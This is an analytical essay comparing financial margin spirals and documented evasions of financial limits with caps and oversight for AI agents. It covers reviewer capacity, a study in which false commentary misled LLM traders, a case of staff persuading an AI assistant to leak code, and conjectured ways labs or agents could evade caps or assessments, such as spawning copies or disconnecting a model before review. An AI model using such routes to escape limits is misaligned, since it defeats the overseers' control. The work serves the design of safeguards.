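Suppose daily volatility triples from 1% to 3% for the trader with a $100 million position. Initial margin also triples, from $3.3 million to $9.9 million. If the trader has $5 million in cash and the price falls 3%, the $3 million loss leaves $2 million for margin. At the old margin rate, $2 million would support a position of about $61 million, so the trader would have to sell $36 million of a position now worth $97 million. At the new rate, it supports only about $20 million, so the trader must sell $77 million, more than twice as much.

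Margin requirements can rise in a crisis even if the clearing house has estimated volatility correctly. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, lenders raise margin because they can't tell why a price fell. If it fell because other traders needed cash, it will probably recover, and the position may be a bargain. A formula based only on volatility still raises the margin requirement.

Bank leverage can produce a similar spiral. Take the bank with 100 in assets and 5 in capital, which holds 20 times its capital. If its assets lose 1%, it has 99 in assets and 4 in capital, or almost 25 times. To get back to 20, it must sell 19 of its assets, nearly a fifth of the total. A 1% gain would let it buy another 19. Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found in *Liquidity and Leverage* (2010) that large American investment banks didn't hold leverage constant in this way, and that their leverage rose as their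 balance sheets grew. Their estimates of risk fell in good times, so each dollar of capital seemed able to support more assets. A fixed leverage ratio restrains that expansion, but a bank already at the minimum still has to raise capital or shrink when it loses money.

### Margin calls in March 2020

The most detailed data on margin in a crisis come from March 2020, when Covid-19 spread and share prices collapsed. The Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO surveyed clearing houses, their members, the members' clients and regulators. The clearing-house survey covered the vast majority of the industry, while the other surveys used samples.

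Variation margin calls by clearing houses rose from about $25 billion a day in February to $140 billion on 9 March. They exceeded $100 billion on at least five more days that month. Required initial margin rose by about $300 billion, or 40%, between the end of February and mid-March. On average, a clearing house's largest five-day increase was about a third, but a few small clearing houses raised their requirements by more than 150% in five days.

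Bigger positions could have caused some of the rise in initial margin, so for the review, clearing houses recalculated it as if everyone had kept the positions they held at the start of March. The recalculated margin rose about as much as actual margin, so most of the increase came from higher volatility and the models' response to it. After the middle of March, the recalculated margin was higher than actual margin in some markets, which suggests that traders had reduced their positions.

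Traders also protected themselves by posting more collateral than the clearing houses required. This excess grew by about $115 billion, bringing the total increase to $415 billion. The review suggests that some members were keeping their usual percentage of spare collateral, which saves trouble during the day. This was sensible for each member, but it tied up more cash when cash was scarce.

The review gives much weaker evidence that margin calls drove prices down. Clients sold some assets to meet the calls, but more than half of those surveyed reported no significant increase in their need for cash. Clients generally avoided fire sales, partly because central banks supported funding markets. The review also warns that margin was not the only or main cause of that month's rush for cash. The data clearly show that margin requirements rose with volatility, but we can't tell from them how far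 the spiral of margin calls and falling prices would have gone without the central banks.

The margin calls were harder to meet because they were unexpected. Only 46% of the clearing members surveyed had the tools and data to estimate a clearing house's margin call before it arrived. About a fifth of clearing houses offered a tool that showed how margin would change if volatility rose.

### Forced sales in days and in minutes

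The spiral was easier to see in the market for gilts (British government bonds) in September 2022. Pension schemes owe payments decades into the future, and the value of those promises changes with interest rates. To match those changes, many schemes invested in funds that borrowed to buy more gilts than the schemes could otherwise afford. Gilt prices collapsed after the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them.

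Suppose such a fund had £100 of its own money and £200 of borrowed money, all in 30-year gilts. If interest rates rose by one percentage point, the price of the gilts would fall by roughly a fifth. The fund would then have £240 of gilts and £40 of its own money, so its leverage would have risen from three to six. To return to three, it would have to sell £120 of gilts, half of what it had left.

Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the funds might have had to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts within a short time. The market had recently been trading about £12 billion a day. The Bank began buying gilts on 28 September, bought £19.3 billion over the next two and a half weeks, and later sold them all. Some of the worst-hit funds pooled money from many small pension schemes. Those schemes often had other assets they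 could have used, but their trustees could not agree to use them and move the cash as fast as gilt prices were falling.

Cryptocurrency exchanges leave even less time because their software enforces margin continuously. When a trader's collateral falls too low, the software starts closing the position without waiting for more cash. On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices dropped sharply after Donald Trump threatened China with new tariffs, and the software began selling. On one exchange, Hyperliquid, the selling could not cover all the losses, so the exchange used its last resort and closed profitable positions on the other side of the losing trades. Tarun Chitra's *Autodeleveraging* (2025) reports that it closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes.

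A trader whose winning trade is closed may have been relying on it to offset losses elsewhere. Someone who owned one cryptocurrency and had bet against a similar one as protection could lose the protection and keep the falling asset. The software closed winning trades to protect the exchange from unpaid losses, and nobody had time to check which positions were reducing traders' risk. Software would probably enforce caps on AI agents too, so it could also remove something that was reducing risk.

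### Whether initial margin is the main problem

Initial margin gets most of the attention because regulators can change the models that set it. In *Procyclicality of CCP margin models* (2020), Pedro Gurrola-Perez of the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, objected to this focus and argued that variation margin drives most calls in a crisis. Variation margin reflects losses traders have already made, so changing a forecasting model would not reduce it. Making initial margin less responsive would also leave clearing houses with less protection when defaults are most likely.

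Clearing houses have an interest in keeping control of their own models, but data from the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO partly support this argument. The largest daily call for initial margin was about half the largest call for variation margin. The gilt crisis also came mostly from losses on leveraged positions rather than from a margin model that suddenly became stricter.

However, the two payments affect the supply of cash differently. A clearing house generally passes variation margin from losing traders to winning ones, so the cash stays in the market, though sometimes with a delay of several hours. The clearing house keeps initial margin, so traders could not use the extra $300 billion to pay other bills while the requirement stayed high. Smoother initial margin requirements would have helped with that part of the problem.

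### Remedies and their cost in calm times

The usual remedy is to collect more margin in calm times so that it needs to rise less in a crisis. European rules require clearing houses to use at least one of three methods: add a buffer of at least 25% and let traders use it up when requirements rise, set a floor based on ten years of price history, or give periods of past stress at least a quarter of the weight in the calculation.

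The table applies some of these ideas to the $100 million position, using an assumed volatility of 2% for the ten-year history behind the floor. The last row shows the result if a clearing house averages ten years of calm prices and 20 days of crisis without giving the crisis extra weight.

| Rule | Margin in calm times | Margin in the crisis | Extra cash needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current volatility only | $3.3 million | $9.9 million | $6.6 million |
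| 25% buffer, used up in the crisis | $4.1 million | $9.9 million | $5.8 million |
| Floor at 2% volatility | $6.6 million | $9.9 million | $3.3 million |
| Plain ten-year average | $3.3 million | $3.4 million | $0.1 million |

The buffer would fully absorb a small rise in volatility, but it does little when volatility triples. The floor halves the extra call, but the trader must post twice as much margin on every calm day, so the same cash supports a position half the size. The plain average avoids a large call only by leaving the clearing house with about a third of the margin it needs.

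Trades made without a clearing house went through something like that last row in March 2020. Most large banks calculate initial margin on these trades with a shared industry model that is designed to respond slowly to volatility. According to the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO, the model's requirements stayed roughly flat. But the share of cases in which one day's price move exceeded the margin rose from less than 1% in February to more than 5% in March, and the average shortfall rose from less than $5 million to more than $100 million. Because margin stayed stable, traders avoided a sudden call but were exposed to larger losses if the other side defaulted.

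Clearing houses that used these remedies aimed for different levels of stability. Some set a tolerance for how much initial margin could rise over five days, ranging from 25% to 80%. After the crisis, 79% of the clearing services surveyed had neither made nor considered any change to their margin methods or their process for margin calls during the day.

Recent policy has mostly tried to make margin calls more predictable. In January 2025, the same three standard-setters published ten proposals for centrally cleared markets, including better tools for simulating margin and more disclosure of how strongly margin models react to market changes. These could help traders keep enough cash ready without weakening the clearing house. British regulators had already gone further after the gilt crisis, asking the pension funds to hold a large enough buffer to survive a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage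 points.

The American leverage changes of 2026 take a different approach. In the 2020 crisis, the Federal Reserve had to exempt government bonds from the leverage ratio for a year so that large banks had room to hold more of them. The lower leverage buffer that took effect in April 2026 should make another emergency exemption less likely. But it also lets banks take on more leverage in calm times, so they may use up the extra room before the next crisis.

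### Whether AI agents would all sell at once

A spiral needs many traders to react in the same way. Project Logos, a joint project of the Bank of England, the Deutsche Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is studying whether language-model agents would do so. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside simpler managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. An outline of the project also includes tests of whether the agents amplify stress and what might restrain them.

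Project Logos has not yet shown whether agents herd. BIS listed it as ongoing in June 2026, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that it was still under way in late November. Breeden has said the project could also test whether agents' goals could include public policy aims, such as keeping markets stable.

Other researchers have published results. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 market scenarios each. They first removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If what remained were random, it would cancel out across many agents. Instead, the models tended to err in the same direction, and more capable pairs of models were more alike. Correlated errors put a limit on how much adding agents can help:

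Variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's behaviour, ρ is the average correlation between agents and N is the number of agents. Only the first term shrinks as N grows. In the experiment, ρ was about 0.5, so even with an unlimited number of agents, the variance would be about half that of a single agent. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 would reduce it only from 55% to 50% of the single-agent variance. Pairs of models from the same company were not significantly more alike than pairs from different companies, so buying from several suppliers might help less than it seems. But the experiment had only 21 pairs of models, so it could easily have missed such a difference.

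Ross and colleagues then let models trade in a simulated market. When the information was accurate, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, because the models agreed and were right. The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary, which said the asset's displayed value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower one. When all the traders were language models, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral. The commentary told agents what to do, so the experiment partly tested obedience, and real news is rarely so unanimous. But the result suggests that agents would be most likely to move together on a day of false rumours.

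AI investors don't always rush to withdraw their money together. Researchers at the ECB compared how different kinds decide whether to pull out of a fund. Simple programs that learned by trial and error all rushed to withdraw, which left them worse off. Language models formed different beliefs about what the others would do, at least when economic theory allowed for either a run or no run. That makes them harder to predict but less likely to all withdraw at once.

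*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) put several language models in a simulated financial system that tracked their balance sheets and commitments. Decisions that protected individual agents repeatedly caused failures for the group, though nobody had told the agents to destabilise it. A rescue depended on enough agents committing early, before defensive behaviour led to more of the same. The gilt crisis also had to be stopped early, but a central bank could do that alone.

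Few financial firms yet give AI agents broad autonomy. Business Quarter cites an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 2% of respondents used such agents, while 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee nevertheless warned in November that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each system worked as intended. It wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority.

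### When an incident cuts every agent's allowance

Limits on agents could tighten abruptly too, whether or not the agents trade in markets. The firm in the worked example has enough reviewers to oversee 21 agents, though its loss limit allows only 15. Suppose one agent sends money to a criminal, and the firm responds by raising its random checks on routine actions from 5% to 20%. Each agent then needs:

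4 + (20% × 96) = 23.2 checks a day

The firm can now oversee only eight agents. If two of its four reviewers spend the week investigating the incident, it can oversee only four agents and would have to stop 11 of its 15, though only one had done anything wrong.

Somebody would then have to finish or undo the work those 11 agents had started, and the remaining reviewers would probably have to do part of it. If the extra work tired them and their detection rate fell from 80% to 60%, the limit would drop to three. One cut could therefore lead to further cuts, although the effect would probably be weaker than in a margin spiral, because a trader's sale can raise volatility for everyone, whereas stopping an agent usually reduces the amount of checking the firm needs. The loop would be more dangerous if the stopped agents had been doing some of the checking.

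A uniform cut could also stop defensive work. Breeden warned that AI is uncovering many software flaws that banks must fix quickly, because attackers can study a published fix to learn how to exploit systems that don't have it yet. If an attack caused a bank's agents to lose their allowances, the agents installing those fixes might stop too, leaving the bank exposed, like the crypto trader who still carried the risk after losing the protection against it.

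An exemption for defensive agents, similar to the hedging exemption in futures markets, could prevent this. The firm would have to choose and test those agents beforehand, because otherwise an attacker could claim to be doing security work, as Mandiant's staff did when they persuaded an AI assistant to leak code. Defensive agents can also do damage. Breeden pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, a security update that disrupted companies' computers.

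The distinction between variation and initial margin suggests a gentler response for the other agents. A firm should stop a faulty agent immediately, just as a trader must pay variation margin on losses already made. Tighter limits on agents that have shown no fault are more like initial margin, because they guard against losses that may never happen. The firm could phase in those limits over several days unless the agents shared the fault. If the agents run on the same model, the firm may not know at first whether they share it, and a short pause for all of them could be worth the disruption.

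Spare reviewers would make such cuts smaller. With 15 agents, the firm has 12.8 discounted checks available per agent and needs only 8.8, so it could raise its random checks from 5% to about 9% without stopping any agents. This spare capacity works like the 25% buffer in margin, but it is expensive in calm times, when the firm seems to be paying for reviewers it doesn't need.

### When a long calm loosens the limits

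A firm with a good safety record can reasonably argue for fewer checks. If 1,000 random checks find no harmful actions, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, and after 10,000 clean checks it is probably below 0.03%. These are 95% confidence limits that assume reviewers miss nothing. A rule based on this evidence might let the firm cut its random checks from 5% of routine actions to 0.5%. Each agent would then need about 4.5 checks a day, and the oversight limit would double from 21 agents to 42.

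The record applies only while the agents and their work stay the same. If the firm switched to a new model with a hidden fault, it might have 42 agents running before anyone noticed. Raising random checks to 20% after an incident would then force it to cut from 42 agents to eight, instead of from 21 to eight. Always checking at least 5% of routine actions and restarting the record whenever the model changed would help, though the firm would run thousands of checks that found nothing.

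Mehta proposes a version of this remedy for whole AI labs. Under Basel rules, supervisors can require banks to build extra capital when lending grows unusually fast and release it when trouble comes. They start by comparing the ratio of total lending to GDP with its long-run trend. Mehta's equivalent, the Capability Surge Index, measures how fast the most important labs' combined Effective Compute-at-Risk is growing over a period of weeks to a few quarters. It also takes into account agents' progress on standard tests and any models that cross preset danger thresholds. A public coordinator would have to respond to the index openly but could decide how much to tighten the controls.

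The design would sensibly tighten controls while capability was growing quickly, before anything had gone wrong. Gradual changes based on past growth would also give labs less reason to race towards a threshold or hide progress just below it. Mehta adds that rules that relax when progress slows are more likely to survive a change of government.

But the index mainly measures growth, and the danger also depends on how much capability labs already have. Suppose their combined score doubles from 100 to 200 in one quarter and then stays there. After a few quarters the measured growth is zero, so the extra controls could relax or disappear even though the score is still 200. Each model would still have the basic controls that its own scores require.

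The index could even fall during a surge, because autonomy scores are relative to the industry's leader. Three labs might have models with equal compute and equal reach, but autonomy scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. If each model's compute counts as 100, the total is 240. If the leading model's autonomy then doubles and nothing else changes, the scores become 1, 0.4 and 0.3, and the total, which is the main part of the index, falls 29% to 170. The test results and danger thresholds might reveal the surge, but only if they measured the right abilities.

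Mehta's index also has no clear equivalent of releasing capital in a crisis. In March 2020, the Bank of England cut its countercyclical requirement for banks from 1% to zero so that they could absorb losses and keep lending. Mehta's controls relax when progress slows, which may have nothing to do with when an incident happens. Relaxing them during an incident could also be dangerous, since weaker controls wouldn't help a lab repair damage the way released capital helps a bank cover losses. An index for agents would probably work better if it used a fixed scale and counted everything the agents already controlled. The reserve it built up should consist of reviewers and tested backup systems, which a firm can use in an emergency without giving any agent more freedom.

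## Records of how financial and compute limits were evaded

A bank or trader who wants to hold more than a rule allows can put up more money or change something the rule depends on. In the best-documented cases, firms moved assets off their balance sheets, hid them around the reporting date, switched to another exchange, or adopted a risk model that gave a lower risk estimate. Much of this was legal at the time.

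### Moving the asset

Before 2007, many large banks set up companies called conduits. A conduit bought mortgages, loans and other assets that typically took three to five years to pay off. It raised the money by selling commercial paper, debt that usually came due within 30 days, and sold new paper to repay the old. Because the assets belonged to the conduit, the bank needed far less capital than if it had held them itself.

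Investors trusted the paper because the bank promised to repay it if the conduit couldn't. American capital rules distinguished between two kinds of promise. A credit guarantee covered losses on the assets and required as much capital as owning them. A liquidity guarantee was supposed to cover only temporary cash shortages, and required no capital until 2004, then a tenth of the normal amount. With a normal requirement of 8%, a bank then needed $8 of capital for $100 of loans on its own balance sheet, but only $0.80 for the same loans in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee.

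*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains how banks made liquidity guarantees, the cheaper promise, cover nearly the same losses as the more expensive one. These guarantees lapsed if the conduit's assets defaulted. But the contracts tied default to slow-moving measures, such as credit ratings or the share of borrowers behind on payments, so investors could almost always collect their money before the assets officially defaulted.

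The study covers nearly every conduit, because the rating agency Moody's published reports on them. In January 2007 there were 301, with $1.24 trillion of paper outstanding, and liquidity guarantees covered 61% of it. Citigroup's conduits had issued about $93 billion, slightly more than the bank's Tier 1 capital. Conduits of the Dutch bank ABN Amro had issued more than twice its Tier 1 capital.

In August 2007, investors began refusing to buy new paper. By December the amount outstanding had fallen by more than a third, and banks had to honour their promises. Only 2.5% of the paper had defaulted by the end of 2008, and none of that had a liquidity guarantee. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, but this range is rough because it assumes that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. The share prices of banks with more conduit exposure fell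 further when the run began, which is some independent evidence of the banks' losses.

Two findings suggest that avoiding capital requirements was an important motive for sponsoring conduits. Banks with less equity relative to their assets issued more paper with liquidity guarantees, which lowered their capital requirements, but did not issue more of the paper that brought no capital relief. Spain and Portugal did not allow the lower requirement for these guarantees, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

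After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, American accounting standard-setters decided that conduits belonged on their sponsors' balance sheets. But in July 2004, bank regulators let banks leave those assets out of the risk-weighted calculation, which left the gap open. They ended that exemption in 2010, when stricter accounting rules also took effect. For most of the following decade, the American market for conduits' commercial paper stayed below $300 billion, less than a quarter of its peak. The run had also scared investors away, so the new rules probably explain only part of the fall. Spain and Portugal are better evidence that such rules work.

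### Moving the date

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, removed assets from its balance sheet for only a few days at a time. It used repos, in which a firm sells bonds and promises to buy them back soon afterwards. A repo works like a loan, so the bonds normally stay on the seller's balance sheet. Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate, described Lehman's version, called Repo 105, in his 2010 report:

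1. Shortly before the end of a quarter, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash.
2. Because the bonds were worth so much more than the cash, accounting rules let Lehman record a sale instead of a loan.
3. Lehman used the cash to repay other debts, so both its assets and its debts looked smaller.
4. A few days into the next quarter, it borrowed money and bought the bonds back.

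A firm with $500 billion of assets and $25 billion of capital has leverage of 20. If it uses Repo 105 to remove $50 billion of assets from its balance sheet, its leverage appears to be 18. Lehman removed about $50 billion in the second quarter of 2008, which cut its reported net leverage from 13.9 to 12.1. Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo, and a former financial controller told Valukas that its only purpose was to shrink the balance sheet. Lehman was trying to reassure investors and rating agencies, who watched its leverage closely. It did not face a legal limit like the Basel leverage ratio.

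In 2011, US accounting standard-setters removed the test that had let Lehman record repos as sales. The Basel leverage ratio also requires banks to count bonds they have sold in a repo as if they still held them. Neither measure stops a bank from cutting its repo business on the day it reports.

Many European banks calculate their leverage ratio on the last day of the quarter, while large American banks use a daily average. In a 2015 paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, Benjamin Munyan found that foreign banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from a large part of the American repo market at each quarter-end. The Bank for International Settlements reported in 2018 that the swings had grown since banks began publishing their Basel leverage ratios in 2015. Year-end cuts in dollar repo borrowing by major euro-area banks rose from about $35 billion to more than $145 billion.

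Banks gain much less from cutting their exposure at quarter-end if they must report a daily average. A bank with $1,000 billion of exposure for 85 days and $900 billion for the last five reports $900 billion under a last-day rule and $994 billion under a daily average. American banks use averages and didn't show the same quarter-end drop, which suggests that averaging works. In 2019 the Basel Committee decided that banks should publish daily averages for repos and similar business, but still let them meet the minimum ratio using the last day's figures.

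### Moving the venue

Amaranth, an American hedge fund, at times in 2006 held as many as 100,000 natural gas contracts for a single month, equivalent to about 5% of the gas the United States used in a year. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used trading records to reconstruct these positions in *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007).

In August 2006 NYMEX, the main regulated exchange for gas futures, told Amaranth to reduce its positions in two contracts close to expiring. Amaranth complied but took equivalent positions on ICE, an electronic exchange. ICE's contracts settled at NYMEX's prices, so Amaranth's overall bet hardly changed. A law from 2000 had exempted exchanges like ICE from position limits, and regulators did not routinely see traders' positions there. Prices turned against Amaranth in September, and it lost about $6 billion.

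Congress extended limits to important contracts on electronic exchanges in 2008, and in 2010 it told the CFTC to set limits that applied across exchanges. A court threw out the CFTC's first attempt in 2012, and the replacement did not take effect until 2021. That rule is looser for cash-settled gas contracts, the kind Amaranth used on ICE, so a trader can still hold a larger position by using another exchange, though regulators can now see the trader's total position. No comparable collapse of a gas trader followed, but the shale boom also made gas cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to tell how much the limits helped.

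### Changing the measure

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. In early 2012 it also held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The bank limited the office's value-at-risk to $95 million. Value-at-risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days.

The Senate subcommittee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) draws on the bank's emails and internal records. In January 2012, the bank and its Chief Investment Office both exceeded their value-at-risk limits. At the end of the month, the bank approved a new model for the office. For the same day's positions, the old model gave a value-at-risk of $132 million and the new one $66 million. The change ended the breach and allowed traders to take on more risk. The office's derivatives portfolio grew from $51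 billion to $157 billion during the first quarter and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

The new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. JPMorgan's own investigation found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved the result and understated the market's volatility. The bank went back to the old model in May, which raised the office's reported average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

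The OCC, the bank's supervisor, had received notice of the breaches and the upcoming model but did not follow up at the time. American supervisors had told banks in 2011 to have models independently reviewed. Later Basel rules require banks to compare their models with each trading desk's actual profits and losses, and the output floor provides a backstop. Little evidence yet shows whether these rules would stop a similar switch, partly because several countries have delayed them.

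### Counterparts in AI

All four methods could work against limits on AI. The change of venue has the clearest public record so far.

| What changes | Financial case | Possible AI counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the asset sits | Conduits | A firm has a contractor run its agents but still bears their losses | Conjecture |
| The date | Repo 105, quarter-end shrinkage | A lab disconnects a model from other systems just before an assessment | Conjecture |
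| The venue | Amaranth | Chinese labs use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres | Observed |
| The measure | JPMorgan's new model | A lab adopts a scoring method that makes its model look less autonomous | Conjecture |
| The apparent holder | Linked trading accounts | An owner spreads activity among accounts or agents | Mostly conjecture |

### Chinese labs and overseas chips

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but for years the rules covered shipments of chips and not their use over the internet. A Chinese lab could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from Southeast Asian data centres. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting chips to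 China, which would violate the older rules, although renting generally did not. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that remote access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions.

Chinese companies could also try to buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. A rule from November 2023 required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary was. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce a later, broader chip rule, which left some doubt about the older requirement. Quartz (2026) describes the question this raised, which was whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that guidance of 31 May 2026 removed the doubt. In it, the Bureau of Industry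 and Security (2026), the US export-control agency, confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied. (The agency shares the initials BIS with the Bank for International Settlements.)

Regulators had already started asking about remote users. In January 2026, the Federal Register (2026) published conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China. In total, a company could ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it shipped to American customers. Buyers had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and applicants had to list remote users in China and several other countries, including users whose ultimate parent was based in one of those countries.

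A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned customers. Tang adds that overseas data centres serving companies from countries such as China and Russia must identify who uses their chips. According to the bureau's announcement (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

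Renting let a company keep using something that a rule limited in one place, as Amaranth's move to ICE did. The November 2026 rule on renting came three years after the 2023 rule on subsidiaries and is too recent to judge. The word "significant" may be one weakness, because a customer might rent a modest amount from each of several data centres, and someone would have to add up the total.

Governments can also suspend ownership-tracing rules for political reasons. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) describes how the bureau extended several export restrictions in September 2025 to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties, alone or together. If three listed companies each owned 20% of a fourth, the fourth would face licence requirements too. Squire Patton Boggs (2025), another law firm, reports that the United States soon suspended the rule until 9 November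 2026. In return, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for many electronic products.

These rules restrict companies and countries, not individual AI agents. But enforcing a cap on agents' compute would require much of the same information, including who is using the chips and who owns that user.

### Splitting activity among agents

An owner could exceed a cap by spreading work among several accounts. An agent might also create helpers that each receive their own allowance, or rely on another agent with wider permissions. Agents have worked around individual restrictions before, but splitting activity to exceed a resource cap is mostly a predicted problem.

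An agent could get around a spending cap without anyone intending it. Suppose a company gives every new agent $100 to spend, and one agent creates 17 copies of itself to finish a job faster. The group can spend $1,800 if each copy counts as a new agent, but only $100 if all 18 count as one. For the cap to be effective, the company would have to decide how to count copies.

Futures regulators face a simpler version of this problem when they combine linked accounts, because people and companies are fairly slow to create and they leave records. Even so, Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021, built huge positions through several banks, none of which could see its total position. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that starting another copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing someone's identity or setting up a company.

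### Counting agents and tracing their owners

Arbel and colleagues, who work in law and philosophy, separate two problems of AI identity. Thin identity means connecting an AI's action to the person or company responsible for it. Thick identity means deciding which pieces of software together make up one agent, with goals that stay reasonably consistent.

Thick identity is much harder to establish. Copies may share a goal or pursue different ones, and some exist for only a few minutes. Models from different companies can work together on one task. An agent can keep its name while its owner replaces its model, instructions and memory one after another. Two agents may behave alike for different reasons, and nobody can reliably infer their goals from their internal workings.

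The paper illustrates the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is happy when either of them succeeds, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so the law has to treat them as a single agent. A cap has a similar weakness, because if two agents pursue the same goal, limiting one may shift the work to the other.

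Their proposed solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation, which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a party to lawsuits. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The owner registers the corporation and gives a managing AI a secret digital key.
2. The manager uses the key to issue limited permissions to other AI systems. One might be able to inspect network settings, while another could spend up to $100.
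3. A bank or shop checks each permission against a public registry before accepting the action.
4. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the permission back to the corporation and its owner.

Websites already prove their identity to browsers in a similar way, so the technology is familiar. The main advantage for a spending cap is that a bank could limit the corporation's account without knowing how many agents use it.

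An owner might then register more corporations. The paper predicts that the cost of registering and funding each one will discourage this, which seems doubtful if the cap is generous. If registration costs $200 and each corporation can spend $5,000, an owner who wants a larger allowance would pay. The cap should therefore apply to everything one person owns or controls, as position limits do. The registry would make this easier, but an owner could still register corporations in somebody else's name.

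Thin identity is probably enough for most caps, because adding up an owner's agents doesn't require deciding where one agent ends and another begins. It fails when agents with different owners work together. The proposed answer is that corporations whose agents pull in different directions will waste their money and disappear, leaving mostly corporations with consistent goals. Even if that happened, it would take time, and it would not show whether two surviving corporations were cooperating, which a regulator would need to know before setting the cap. Nobody has tested the scheme yet.

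Arbel and colleagues also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because some agents would lie about who they represented and some businesses would prefer not to ask. They want the law to require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them, possibly with shared liability for businesses that fail to check. The November chip rule similarly requires data centres to identify their customers.

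Tomašev and colleagues propose a registry for the markets in which agents trade. Each agent would need an unforgeable identifier linked to its legal owner, and any agent it helped create would be linked to the same owner. Monitoring software would look for supposedly independent agents that fixed prices or passed money around in circles. The monitoring could catch some cooperation between agents with different owners, but it could also flag honest agents that reached the same decision because they used the same model.

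### Mehta's answers to gaming

Mehta considers gaming the most important structural weakness of the proposed safety metrics, because labs could improve their scores without making their models safer. Mehta proposes three main remedies. Standard factor tables would give written rules for scoring a model's autonomy and reach, so that any trained assessor would get the same result. Under dual disclosure, a lab would report its own estimate alongside the standard one. Outside auditors could check how the lab assigned its scores, and the lab would face penalties for serious misreporting.

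Dual disclosure would be most useful against a switch like JPMorgan's. With the old model's $132 million and the new model's $66 million side by side, anyone could see that the drop came from the model, not the positions. Someone would still have to act on the difference, and the OCC's failure to follow up shows that a supervisor may not. A rule could make the response automatic by applying the higher figure until a reviewer explained the gap.

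The tables would make scores consistent, but the scores could still be wrong. The 10% charge for liquidity guarantees was also a standard factor, and banks applied it as the rules required, although the guarantees exposed them to nearly all of the risk. A table for AI agents could contain a similar mistake, and labs would have a reason to design their systems to exploit it. Mehta leaves the tables for future work, so it is not yet clear whether assessors could agree on them.

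Mehta wants the tables to act like the output floor in banking, but describes that floor as a cap on banks' own risk estimates, when it is actually a minimum. Even a true minimum could fail in Mehta's system, because the controls depend on tiers. Suppose the standard table gives the example research agent a score of 6.4 × 10²⁵, while the lab's own estimate is 3.15 × 10²⁵. With a floor of 72.5%, the lab could use:

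72.5% × 6.4 × 10²⁵ ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the model would fall below it. A 27.5% discount has a limited effect on a bank's capital requirement, which changes gradually, but here it could remove a whole set of controls. It would be safer to let the standard score alone decide the tier.

Mehta's controls would rely on measurements over time, so a lab would gain less from making a model look safe on a single day. The record of quarter-end repos supports this. Suppose a model has a reach score of 0.25 for 85 days and 0.05 for the last five days before an assessment. A single reading at the assessment would give 0.05, while the 90-day average would be about 0.24. However, the average depends on complete daily records, and a lab that kept those records itself could leave out the busiest days.

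Outside audits are the most promising remedy for missing records, but they can fail. Valukas found that Lehman's outside auditor, Ernst & Young, knew about Repo 105 and did not challenge Lehman's failure to disclose it. Auditors of AI labs would need records that the lab doesn't control, such as cloud providers' logs and bank statements. They would also need permission to examine contractors and affiliates. Otherwise, a lab could move its agents to them, as banks moved loans into conduits.

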